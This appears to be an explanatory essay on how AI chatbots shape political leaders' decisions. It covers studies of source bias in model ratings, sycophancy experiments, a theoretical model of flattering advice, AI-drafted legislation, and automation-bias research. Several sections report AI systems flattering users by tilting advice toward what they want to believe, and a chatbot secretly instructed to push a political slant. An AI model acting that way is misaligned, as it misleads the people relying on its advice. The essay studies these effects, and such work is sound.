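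Loi then registered a larger study in advance, which put each question in a separate request and collected 2,976 usable ratings from six systems. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average rating of 0.36 when the source was CODEPINK, an American antiwar group, and 0.64 when the source was College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.74 and 0.72, respectively. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both scores, so the effect depended on the combination of the source and the argument. GPT-4o showed no sizeable effect of this kind on any pair. The study had no version without a source, so its results can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the security argument's rating or College Republicans' name raised it.

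Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a much bigger experiment in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, in which four models made 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements. In one example that Loi discusses, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement had no source and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

Paying attention to sources is often sensible. Loi argues that when readers can't check a claim themselves, it matters who made it and whether they lost anything by saying it. But it's a problem when doubts about whether a group really said something lower the score for the argument's quality. An official could avoid some of this by asking about the argument with the name removed, then asking about the source separately. This effect differs from sycophancy because it doesn't depend on the user's own views, so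 a minister who hid her opinions would still be exposed to it.

### Whether flattery changes decisions

A flattering answer may have little effect if the reader discounts it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, sharing money with a stranger and supporting public policies. Each participant read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, while others first talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

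The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it, and it offered 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided alone (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected people to move apart, and only 10% had expected them to move together by as much as they did.

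The more sycophantic chatbot favoured supporting arguments by 59 points, compared with 29 for the ordinary chatbot. People who used it converged less in their views than those who used the ordinary one, but still did not end up further apart than those with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies. They found that the ordinary chatbot's sycophancy was about average, with no sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

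They suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, leaving the useful facts in the answer. This fits the finding that people who used AI less often, and so were presumably less familiar with how it behaves, converged less. However, *Advising or Convincing?* cites research in which telling users that a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it without reliably reducing its influence on them. Perhaps people learn to discount flattery through practice, which a warning can't replace.

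This is the best evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice simply reinforces what people already think, but it may not apply to heads of government. The participants hadn't announced their positions to the country, and they had no aides who would suffer for contradicting them. They were also still deciding. Lee, by contrast, had been calling since January for the chiefs to attend, and by his own account he used Gemini to answer critics, so its advice could hardly have moved him toward their view. Any effect would have been on the people who read his post. They saw the conclusion without having had the conversation, so they had less chance to notice any flattery.

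### A model of political advice

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin use a theoretical model to work out when an AI that tries to please people will mislead them most. In the model, a person seeks political advice from an AI that knows more than they do about some fact that matters to the choice. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person feels after hearing the answer, so it has a reason to tilt its advice toward what the person would like to believe. The model is useful even if real chatbots don't want anything, because training that rewards both correct and well-liked answers could have the same result.

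A stripped-down version with simpler equations than a full model would need shows the logic. Suppose the flood minister wants to know how much her country should spend on defences, and let

- θ be the right amount, which the AI knows;
- p be her prior belief, meaning her estimate before she asks;
- b be the amount she would like to be right;
- m be the amount the AI recommends;
- w be how far she moves from her own estimate toward the AI's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way);
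- λ be how much the AI cares about pleasing her compared with being accurate.

After reading the advice she believes the right amount is p + w(m − p). The AI picks m to make two things small at once: the squared error in its advice, (m − θ)², and λ times the squared gap between her new belief and the one she would like to hold. Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = p + r(θ − p) + t(b − p), where r = 1/(1 + λw²) and t = λw/(1 + λw²).

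The advice starts from her own estimate. The second term moves it toward the truth, but r is less than 1, so the AI passes on only part of the news. The last term tilts the advice toward her wishes. It depends on b − p, the gap between what she would like to be true and what she already thinks is true, and disappears when that gap is zero.

Suppose a minister thinks the right amount is £600 million when it is really £700 million. She moves halfway toward whatever the AI recommends (w = 0.5), and the AI gives equal weight to pleasing her and being accurate (λ = 1). Then r is 0.8 and t is 0.4. If she would be happy to spend £600 million, the AI recommends £680 million, which is only £20 million too low. If she wishes £400 million were enough, it recommends exactly £600 million. The £80 million it subtracts to please her cancels the £80 million it adds for accuracy, so she gets her own estimate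 back as if it were independent confirmation.

Egorov and Sonin find that distortion by an AI does the most damage when what a person believes differs from what she wants to believe. A minister, for example, might suspect that her favourite project is failing and want to hear that it isn't. Distortion is milder in the echo chambers people usually worry about, where someone already believes what she wants to believe, because the AI can please her without moving her beliefs far. According to Northwestern University's summary of the research, Egorov thinks that people whose beliefs and wishes conflict are probably the most likely to consult an AI.

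Readers who understand the AI's incentive can subtract the predictable tilt, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants may have done. They still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the advice changes less when the truth changes. In the example, a £100 million change in the right amount moves the advice by only £80 million, which random variation in the wording can more easily hide. Readers who don't understand the incentive mistake the tilt for information, and in Egorov and Sonin's model this makes their factual beliefs diverge along political lines. Better-informed people get less tilted advice. In the stripped-down version, this is because their w is smaller, so the AI can gain less by tilting.

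The theory also suggests a test for cases in which nobody knows the truth. A researcher can vary what users say they believe and want, then measure how the advice changes. In the flood example, if a user's stated estimate and wish both rose by £100 million while the truth stayed the same, the recommendation would rise by £20 million. The £80 million gap between the two increases measures how strongly the advice responds to the facts. An AI designed only for accuracy would give the same recommendation as before.

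This is still a theory, and it depends on the assumption about the AI's objective. No one has shown that a leader's chatbot behaves this way, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure how torn their participants were. The theory does suggest looking for the tilt in advice to leaders who are torn, so Lee is probably not the best example. By his own account, he was sure of his position and wanted it to be right, so the tilt in the answer he got should have been small. The wording of his question is at least as plausible an explanation.

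### Human flatterers

In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". The £600 million recommendation would be an example, as would the reply to Merz's office that his position was better supported by the evidence.

Human advisers flattered leaders long before chatbots existed. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* reviews older economic theories in which advisers lean toward what a client already believes or recommend the options that look best to the client. It also cites research showing that people who judge a source by whether it agrees with them come to trust like-minded sources too much, even if their own reasoning is only slightly biased. Both problems can occur without AI. When President Lee posted Gemini's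 answer, Kim Min-ji reports, the opposition politician Lee Ki-in asked how few blunt aides the president must have if he had to lecture his critics with a chatbot. If the aides were already telling the president what he wanted to hear, Gemini may not have made the advice he received any worse.

In some ways a flattering chatbot is easier to handle than a flattering aide. A minister can't easily hide her opinions from an aide who has worked for her for ten years, but she can leave them out of a prompt. She can also ask the chatbot the same question again, pretending to hold the opposite view, and compare the answers. An aide would find this strange and would probably remember her real view. AlgorithmWatch supports trying several prompts for any task. Bryson likes to put hard questions to several independent models, preferably from different countries, just as she would ask people from different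 academic backgrounds.

Yarhi-Milo's warning about authority is harder to dismiss. If Lee had posted "I asked my press secretary", nobody would have taken the answer for a neutral ruling on the constitution, because a press secretary works for the president. A chatbot has no obvious loyalty to him, so its agreement looks like a second opinion. It may not be one if he wrote the question, or if the prompt revealed the answer he hoped for. Shortly after presenting an answer of his own, Kim Jae-won made much the same complaint, that Lee was using Gemini to present unfounded claims "as if they were true".

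Chatbots are also available when aides are not. A leader who uses one to organise his thoughts, as Germany's digital minister says he often does for an hour or two a day, may form a view before any official can object. By the time officials see the idea, it may be well structured and backed by arguments, and telling the leader he is wrong will take more courage than it would have earlier.

To find out whether AI flatters leaders more than people do, researchers would have to give officials and chatbots the same evidence and the same hint about what the minister wants, then compare how far each set of memos shifts toward the minister's view. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had a chatbot with people who had no adviser, but every president has advisers. Their result makes it plausible that a sycophantic chatbot is better than no adviser, but it doesn't show whether one is better than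 a frank official who knows the subject and has to face the minister afterward. Bryson argues that for a president to stay in control, powerful people need to be part of a network that holds them to account. A chatbot can supply an objection when someone asks for one, but it can't press that objection on a leader who doesn't want to hear it.

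## How AI drafts the options and bills that leaders choose from

A chatbot that can't press an objection on a leader can still affect what she decides, because leaders mostly choose from lists that somebody else has drafted. The drafter can leave something out, as in the flood example, where the minister never saw the option of moving coastal residents. The drafter may also set the default, which is what happens if she does nothing. A note ending "work on the city walls starts on Friday unless you object" gives the walls an advantage over the other options. Somebody also has to choose the criteria for comparing the options. City walls will probably come top if a table ranks schemes by cost per home protected, but village schemes may overtake them if the table also counts farmland.

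The order in which a group votes on options can decide the result. Suppose three ministers disagree about how to spend flood money. Anna prefers walls, then repairs, then village schemes. Ben prefers repairs, then village schemes, then walls. Clara prefers village schemes, then walls, then repairs. They vote on two options, then vote between the winner and the third. If they start with walls against repairs, walls win and then lose to village schemes. If they start with repairs against village schemes, repairs win and then lose to walls. The option left until last wins each time, so the person who writes the agenda can pick the winner without having a vote.

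### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, shows how much an official gains by controlling the options other people choose from. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget puts a single proposal to the voters. If the voters reject it, the budget goes back to a fixed level, such as last year's.

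The same logic applies to a single minister. Suppose she wants to spend £50 million a year on clearing rivers, current spending is £20 million, and she judges any proposal by its distance from £50 million. Her officials offer her one alternative to the current budget, which she can only accept or reject. Rejecting it would leave spending £30 million below what she wants, so she accepts any amount between £20 million and £80 million. At exactly £80 million she is indifferent, so officials who want the largest budget would propose £79 million. She would accept this by her own standard, and end up spending £29 million more than she wanted.

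The officials' power depends on how much she dislikes the current budget. If the current budget were 40, she would reject anything above 60, but if it were zero, she would accept anything up to 100. Giving her more options helps only if one of them is closer to the budget she wants than those already offered. If the officials' paper offers 75, 85 and 95, she would choose 75, so the two higher options only appear to give her more choice.

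This applies to AI only by analogy, because Romer and Rosenthal's official has a goal and can stop anyone else from making a proposal, whereas a language model need not have a goal and a minister can always ask it for another list. But omissions can leave her far from what she wants even if nobody intends them. Suppose a drafter with no aim offers her one amount, picked at random between 0 and 100. She accepts it 60% of the time, and the accepted amount is on average 15 away from her preference. Otherwise she stays at 20, which is 30 away. Her average distance is therefore 21, which isn't much better than the 30 she would get if greedy officials wrote the proposal.

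Three amounts picked independently would cut the average miss to about 12. Three amounts all near 75 would hardly help, and a language model may well produce these because it favours likely text. The minister in this example also knows she wants 50, whereas a real minister can't ask for a missing option she has never thought of.

### Chatbots in legislatures

It's hard to measure how much of this drafting AI already does. In National Conference of State Legislatures surveys of US state legislative staff, 20% of respondents said they used generative AI in their work in 2024 and 44% said so in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025). The 2024 survey drew only 79 responses from 40 states, so its 20% is about 16 people.

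Will Clark, who presented the association's early results in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by State Legislatures* (2024), thinks the real number is higher because the survey counts only people "willing to admit that they're using this" (quoted in the newsletter State of the Art). But people who use AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. The figures also don't separate aides who use AI to proofread from those who use it to draft bills. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers increasingly turn to AI for legislative work* (2025) reports that most states had no official policy on staff use.

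Bobic and Larreal (2026) interviewed more than a dozen Democratic senators who use chatbots. Angus King asked Claude about wind and solar capacity during a hearing, just before he questioned the energy secretary. Brian Schatz used AI to analyse the many grant requests he reviews for the Senate committee that allocates federal spending, although he thinks AI is wrong more often than people are. Schatz's use is closer to agenda setting than King's, because King only wanted a fact that his staff could check, while an analysis of many requests can determine which ones get a careful reading.

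*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post article based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, describes a Republican aide who writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. His subcommittee has also asked AI which witnesses to call for a hearing and what members might ask them. AI's suggestions could therefore affect whose testimony members hear.

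No regulation requires legislation to be drafted by a person, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* House guidance allows AI to help write a bill but not to finalise it. Most of the staffers the Post interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had disciplined someone for breaking them.

State lawmakers often have less help. Some in Kansas have used chatbots to summarise bills before a hearing or vote, according to Kansas News Service's *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation. Kent Roe, a member of the state's lower house, uses the chatbot Grok to improve his proposals. He sees this as a more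 evolved version of how lawmakers have always borrowed text from other states and interest groups, according to News From The States.

Roe has a point. A lawmaker without staff might otherwise rely on a lobbyist's draft, and a chatbot usually has no client who wants an exemption slipped into the bill. But the lawmaker can more easily tell which clauses to distrust in a draft from the dairy industry than in one from a chatbot.

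Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he had tested an AI tool on his government's pension legislation and found it "astonishing what the AI offered, even down to specific wording", AlgorithmWatch reports. He didn't name the tool.

Some tools restrict the options on purpose. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, released a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it prepared with a "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). A special procedure lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but the Byrd Rule requires every provision in those bills to affect the budget. The bot searches documents and generates text that meets this rule, so it should leave out any idea that doesn't. That seems fairly harmless, because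 the committee knows about the restriction and the Senate could strike those ideas out anyway.

Transformer describes a commercial tool, PolicyNote, that both helps draft legislation and forecasts what will happen to bills. This combination is more worrying because a drafter who sees a poor forecast for an idea may drop it before any politician has considered it, and then nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

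### The Claude text in an amendment summary

In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its summary contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded" because a staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer without removing them. The New Republic's headline, *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*, claims more than anyone has shown. Luna said her staff had used AI only to check the summary's spelling and grammar. But in another post the same day, which The Advocate reproduces, she called it "an AI summary of the bill", which suggests that AI did more than check the text.

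Luna (2026), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would require the secretary of defence to designate military support at the border with Mexico as a named operation with its own budget line. The text, stamped 22 June, contains no trace of a chatbot, although that doesn't prove nobody used one. One clause says that nothing in the section authorises the use of military force. Another excludes support for civilian law enforcement agencies from the definition of the support covered. A summary that omitted either clause would give a rather different impression of the amendment.

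AI worked only on the summary, but that is not very reassuring, because members had hundreds of amendments to consider and most members probably read summaries of most of them. A careless paste revealed that a chatbot had been used, but if a staffer had deleted one line, the summary would have looked like any other.

Luna also wrote that "NO legislation is ever drafted with AI", because all House bills come from a legal office that is prohibited from using it. The aide's use of Copilot to write spending amendments is evidence against this claim, as is the legal office's own experience.

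### Lawyers who correct AI drafts

The House Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into legal text. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises a Politico investigation, which found that congressional staffers and outside groups now use Claude and ChatGPT to write the drafts they send there. One anonymous person who has advised the office estimated that its lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than they would writing the bills from scratch. The head of the office, Warren Burke, has testified that outsiders' text often takes significantly longer to review whether a person or a computer wrote it, so drafts that lobbyists write without AI presumably slow the office too.

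The request totals are weak evidence of a surge in requests. In the first 60 days of the current Congress, the office received 5,623 requests, 72% more than in the same period of the previous one. But over the first 13 months it received 23,239, only 5.7% more than in the previous Congress, which means that requests in the 11 months after the first 60 days fell by about 6%. The burden could still have grown if each draft takes longer to fix, but measuring that would require data on lawyers' hours.

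Some of the mistakes amount to policy choices. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a family's tax by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction cuts it by $220 if the family pays 22% on its last dollar of income, and by nothing if it pays no income tax. Someone who works with the office told Politico that a definition can have a similar effect. If a bill defines "state" as one of the 50 states, its programme may give nothing to Washington, DC, or tribal nations. A member who asked only for "help with childcare costs" may not realise that the draft determines who gets the help.

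In January 2024, a list of AI uses in a U.S. Congress hearing record (2024) limited bill drafting to correcting grammar, refining drafts and summarising. Practice has moved well beyond that, though Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber. According to The New Republic, an Arizona state representative used AI to draft a law on deepfakes that the governor later signed.

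### Fifteen Romanian bills

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested whether language models can reproduce the official case for a bill. They collected 15 Romanian legislative proposals on subjects such as labour and criminal law, each with the official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. They gave six models a description of each bill and asked them to write the most likely memorandum. Each model did this five times per bill, producing 450 texts. A language model then scored each text from 1 to 5 on how closely it matched the real memorandum.

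Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.64, and two versions of GPT-5 averaged 4.63. Meta's three Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4.00. The leading models wrote 5,500 to 8,600 characters per text, compared with 2,900 to 3,200 for the Llama models. Longer texts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.56 across all the texts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

If the grader rewards length itself, part of the gap between the two groups of models isn't real. But a longer answer also has room for more of the official arguments, so it may deserve a higher score. And because the three best models also wrote the longest answers, the correlation between length and score may largely reflect the difference between the two groups. Researchers could test whether length alone raises scores by padding short answers without adding any arguments. The scores were also coarse. The grader never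 gave one below 3, and it gave one Llama model exactly 4 for its coverage of the arguments 97% of the time.

The models did best on bills that carried out European Union directives or changed procedures, averaging 4.53, and worst on politically unusual ones, such as a bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution, which averaged 3.93. A model can follow a familiar template to explain why a directive should be carried out, but it may have no information about the local politics behind funding one religious institution, so it gives a reason that would suit many such bills. Claude Haiku often produced the right kind of argument but supported it with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

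Lucau and Voicu fear that such well-organised texts will discourage busy staff from checking them. They didn't test this, as no legislators or staff took part. They also didn't ask the models to propose alternatives, so the study can't show how good a model's options would be. All 15 bills already existed, and the official memorandum gives the public case for a bill, which may not be why politicians wanted it. But the scores do suggest that a model can now write a respectable rationale for any bill within a minute. Legislators could once treat a careful rationale as a sign that somebody had thought the bill through, but it is now much weaker evidence of that.

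### The American tariff formula

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on most of the world, with separate rates for dozens of countries. Observers soon worked out that the administration had divided the US trade deficit in goods with each country by US goods imports from that country, then halved the result. If a country sells Americans goods worth $100 million and buys $20 million worth from them, the deficit is 80% of imports and the tariff is 40%. Countries for which this formula gave less than 10% got a 10% tariff.

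The Office of the US Trade Representative published a more impressive-looking version of the formula, with two Greek letters in the denominator. One stood for how strongly demand for imports responds to prices, and the other for how much tariffs raise those prices. The office set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1, so they had no effect on the answer. The formula produced high tariffs on some very poor countries, whose people sell goods to Americans but can't afford to buy much in return.

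According to AlgorithmWatch, users found that several chatbots gave much the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, and warned that it was simplistic and risky. Many people concluded that the administration had got its formula from a chatbot, but nobody has produced a prompt, a draft or a witness to show this. AlgorithmWatch calls the example "admittedly unprovable", although it also writes that the administration seems to have taken the chatbots' answers and applied them.

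A match between the two formulas is some evidence that officials asked a chatbot, but how much depends on how likely they were to come up with the same formula by themselves. The formula takes one division and uses figures that any trade ministry has to hand. Suppose that before seeing it we gave a 20% chance that officials had asked a chatbot for one. Suppose also that they would have reached this formula 80% of the time with a chatbot and 40% of the time without one. The match then raises the chance that they asked a chatbot from 20% to 33%. If they would have reached it only 5% of the time without a chatbot, the chance rises to 80%. The argument is about how likely officials were to reach the formula without a chatbot, and people who find the formula absurd tend to assume that this was unlikely.

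The people who questioned the chatbots also knew what they were looking for, which may have affected how they phrased their questions. Repeating the test now would be less reliable because newer models have probably learned the formula from news reports about the tariffs. A fairer test would use a model trained before April 2025, with web search turned off, and questions written by someone who had never seen the formula. Even this test could only show that a chatbot might have suggested the formula, and an investigator would need the officials' own records to show that one did.

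If a chatbot did suggest the formula, the announcement must have left out its warnings. Even when a chatbot attaches every appropriate warning to an option, an official in a hurry may copy the formula without them.

### Whether AI widens or narrows the range of ideas

Some leaders use chatbots to get more options. AlgorithmWatch reports that when Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, has Claude organise his thoughts, he also asks it for two or three more ideas. He then thinks about the answer and asks again, usually for four or five rounds. That could give him eight to fifteen extra ideas in a session, and at least one would probably be new to him.

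AI can give each minister more options while leaving the government as a whole with fewer. Suppose ten ministries each think of four ways to reduce flood damage, for a total of 15 different ideas. If they all then start using the same chatbot and each produces the same seven ideas, every minister has more to choose from, but the government has eight fewer ideas.

In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Policy options drafted with AI might not follow the same pattern. Laws, budgets and existing pipes and roads limit what officials can propose, so their options may be quite similar even without AI. Similarity may also do less harm in policy than in fiction, because a country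 needs only one good flood plan, while readers want a variety of stories.

A minister who asks a chatbot for a conservative, a liberal and a green flood plan may get three plans that differ less than expected. Lucau and Voicu cite a study in which language models given opposing political identities debated one another and still drifted toward left-leaning positions.

Researchers could test this directly by giving many teams of officials the same policy problem and letting a random half use AI. They would count the distinct options within each team and across all the teams, and ask specialists to judge the options without knowing which teams had used AI. Some of the teams using AI could also write their own list before opening the chatbot. If their lists covered more ground than those of teams that started with the chatbot, ministries could adopt that order of work at almost no cost.

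Under the agenda-setter model, AI could help most by giving leaders options that their officials left out. The officials who offered £80 million for clearing rivers relied on the minister having no other proposal. If she asks a chatbot and it suggests £55 million, she can choose that instead and miss her preference by £5 million rather than £30 million. This helps a minister who distrusts her department, or a legislator who has only a lobbyist's draft. But the alternatives have to come from a separate source, and offices that use the same AI model may share its omissions. Members of Congress can turn to the Congressional Research Service, their in-house think tank, but its parent, the Library of Congress, has asked for $5.4 million to build an AI platform, partly to support the service's work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says*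 (2026).

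## When officials follow AI advice and when they reject it

An AI model can add an option to a minister's list or a figure to her briefing, but this affects a decision only if somebody accepts it. People can make the mistake of accepting a machine's output when the available evidence should have led them to reject it, which is called automation bias, or the opposite mistake of rejecting output because it comes from a machine, even when it is good, which is called algorithm aversion.

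People had followed faulty automated systems and rejected correct ones before chatbots existed, with fatal results. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, when the Patriot missile system's automated tracking failed and its operators' usual practice was to favour the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. By its account, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

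### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments on advice have three steps. A participant makes a first judgement, receives the advice and then makes a final judgement. If the judgements are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an official thinks a sea wall will cost £40 million. A model estimates £60 million, and she settles on £55 million. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way toward the model's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her own estimate, and 1 that she adopted the model's. If both initial estimates had been £40 million, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

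Whether a weight of 0.75 is sensible depends on how accurate the model is compared with the official. Suppose her estimates are typically off by £10 million and the model's by £5 million, neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. Moving three quarters of the way towards the model's estimate would cut her typical error to about £4.5 million, which is better than either could do alone. If the model is typically off by £20 million, the same weight would raise her error to about £15 million. The best weight is h² / (h² + a²), where h is her typical error and a is the model's, which gives 0.8 for the good model and 0.2 for the bad one. Heavy reliance therefore makes her worse off only if the advice is worse than her own judgement, and giving the good model a weight of 0.2 would also be a mistake.

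The same willingness to follow advice can help or hurt people. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. If those effects stayed the same however often the chatbot was right, it would have to be right more than about 60% of the time for people to benefit from listening to it. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank, and disclosing the bank's interest, didn't weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive also influenced people's choices, but significantly less.

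*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Experiments that ask participants for a first judgement may therefore understate how much officials rely on AI, because an official whose briefing already contains the model's figure may never form her own estimate.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments in 2022, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The researchers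 described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and chose at random whether its recommendation was right. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

They switched 23% of the time. After AI advice, how often they switched depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and only people with a lot of knowledge trust it about the right amount.

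The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Only 25 participants answered both of the AI knowledge questions correctly, so the expert end of the curve is based on few people. Switching also includes changing a wrong answer to a right one, which is not a bias. And participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where random guessing would average 2.5. Many first answers must have been close to guesses, and it is sensible to abandon a guess when a well-tested system disagrees.

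Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. The comparison group switched to a wrong AI answer in 9% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%, including rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 18.2% for the comparison group and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but this description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

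Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. Skill at the task is another plausible explanation, because the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the comparison group 52%. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the two surveys, and the comparison group came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and cadets have not yet had to make such a judgement while in command.

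The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures probably exaggerate aversion, because the study seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as having rejected its advice. The study counts 516 rounds, close to the total we would expect if it included every round with AI advice. That total is about 524, since 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice.

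### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials make decisions about many people who belong to groups that face prejudice. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether such prejudice affects how people treat an algorithm's advice. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

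In the first experiment, 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the human expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result, and it also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. This happened about as much with the human expert's predictions as with the algorithm's.

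Selective adherence could make a fair algorithm produce unfair results. Suppose software wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. If officials act on 50 of the predictions about the majority and 70 of those about the minority, the human check has added a bias that wasn't in the software. Auditing only the software wouldn't reveal this bias, nor would calculating that officials followed 60% of the predictions overall.

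In their third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. This is encouraging, but the experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that discriminated against people with foreign backgrounds. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also be more careful than the public, and a single experiment conducted after the scandal can't separate these explanations.

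Another experiment makes the first explanation more plausible, because a reminder changed what officials did. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* tested 538 managers, who each made four decisions. When the researchers reminded them that discrimination in hiring was illegal, they gave AI advice priority over human advice. They may have thought that the AI was fairer or that following it would be easier to defend. The researchers also compared managers' and an AI's assessments of 2,000 real job candidates, and found that combining them may reduce ethnic bias. Because the manager and the AI assess each candidate separately, the manager can't follow the AI only when it confirms a prejudice.

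### Dividing a city budget

Unlike the aircraft software, a chatbot can argue for its advice, as a human adviser can. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, to act as a city's mayor and divide its remaining money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot, GPT-3.5, to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

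Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot and Republicans who talked to the liberal one both moved an average of about 8.4% of the budget away from what their own party tends to favour, after conversations that averaged five messages. The Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and raised public safety by 3.0 and veterans' services by 5.5. The Republicans raised education by 5.0 and welfare by 3.4, and cut public safety by 6.6 and veterans' services by 1.8, although the change for veterans' services could be due to chance. If the flood minister shifted the same share of her £600 million, about £50 million would go to different schemes.

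Just over half of the participants given a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. This suggests that a minister may notice a slant in AI advice without being able to correct for it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias.

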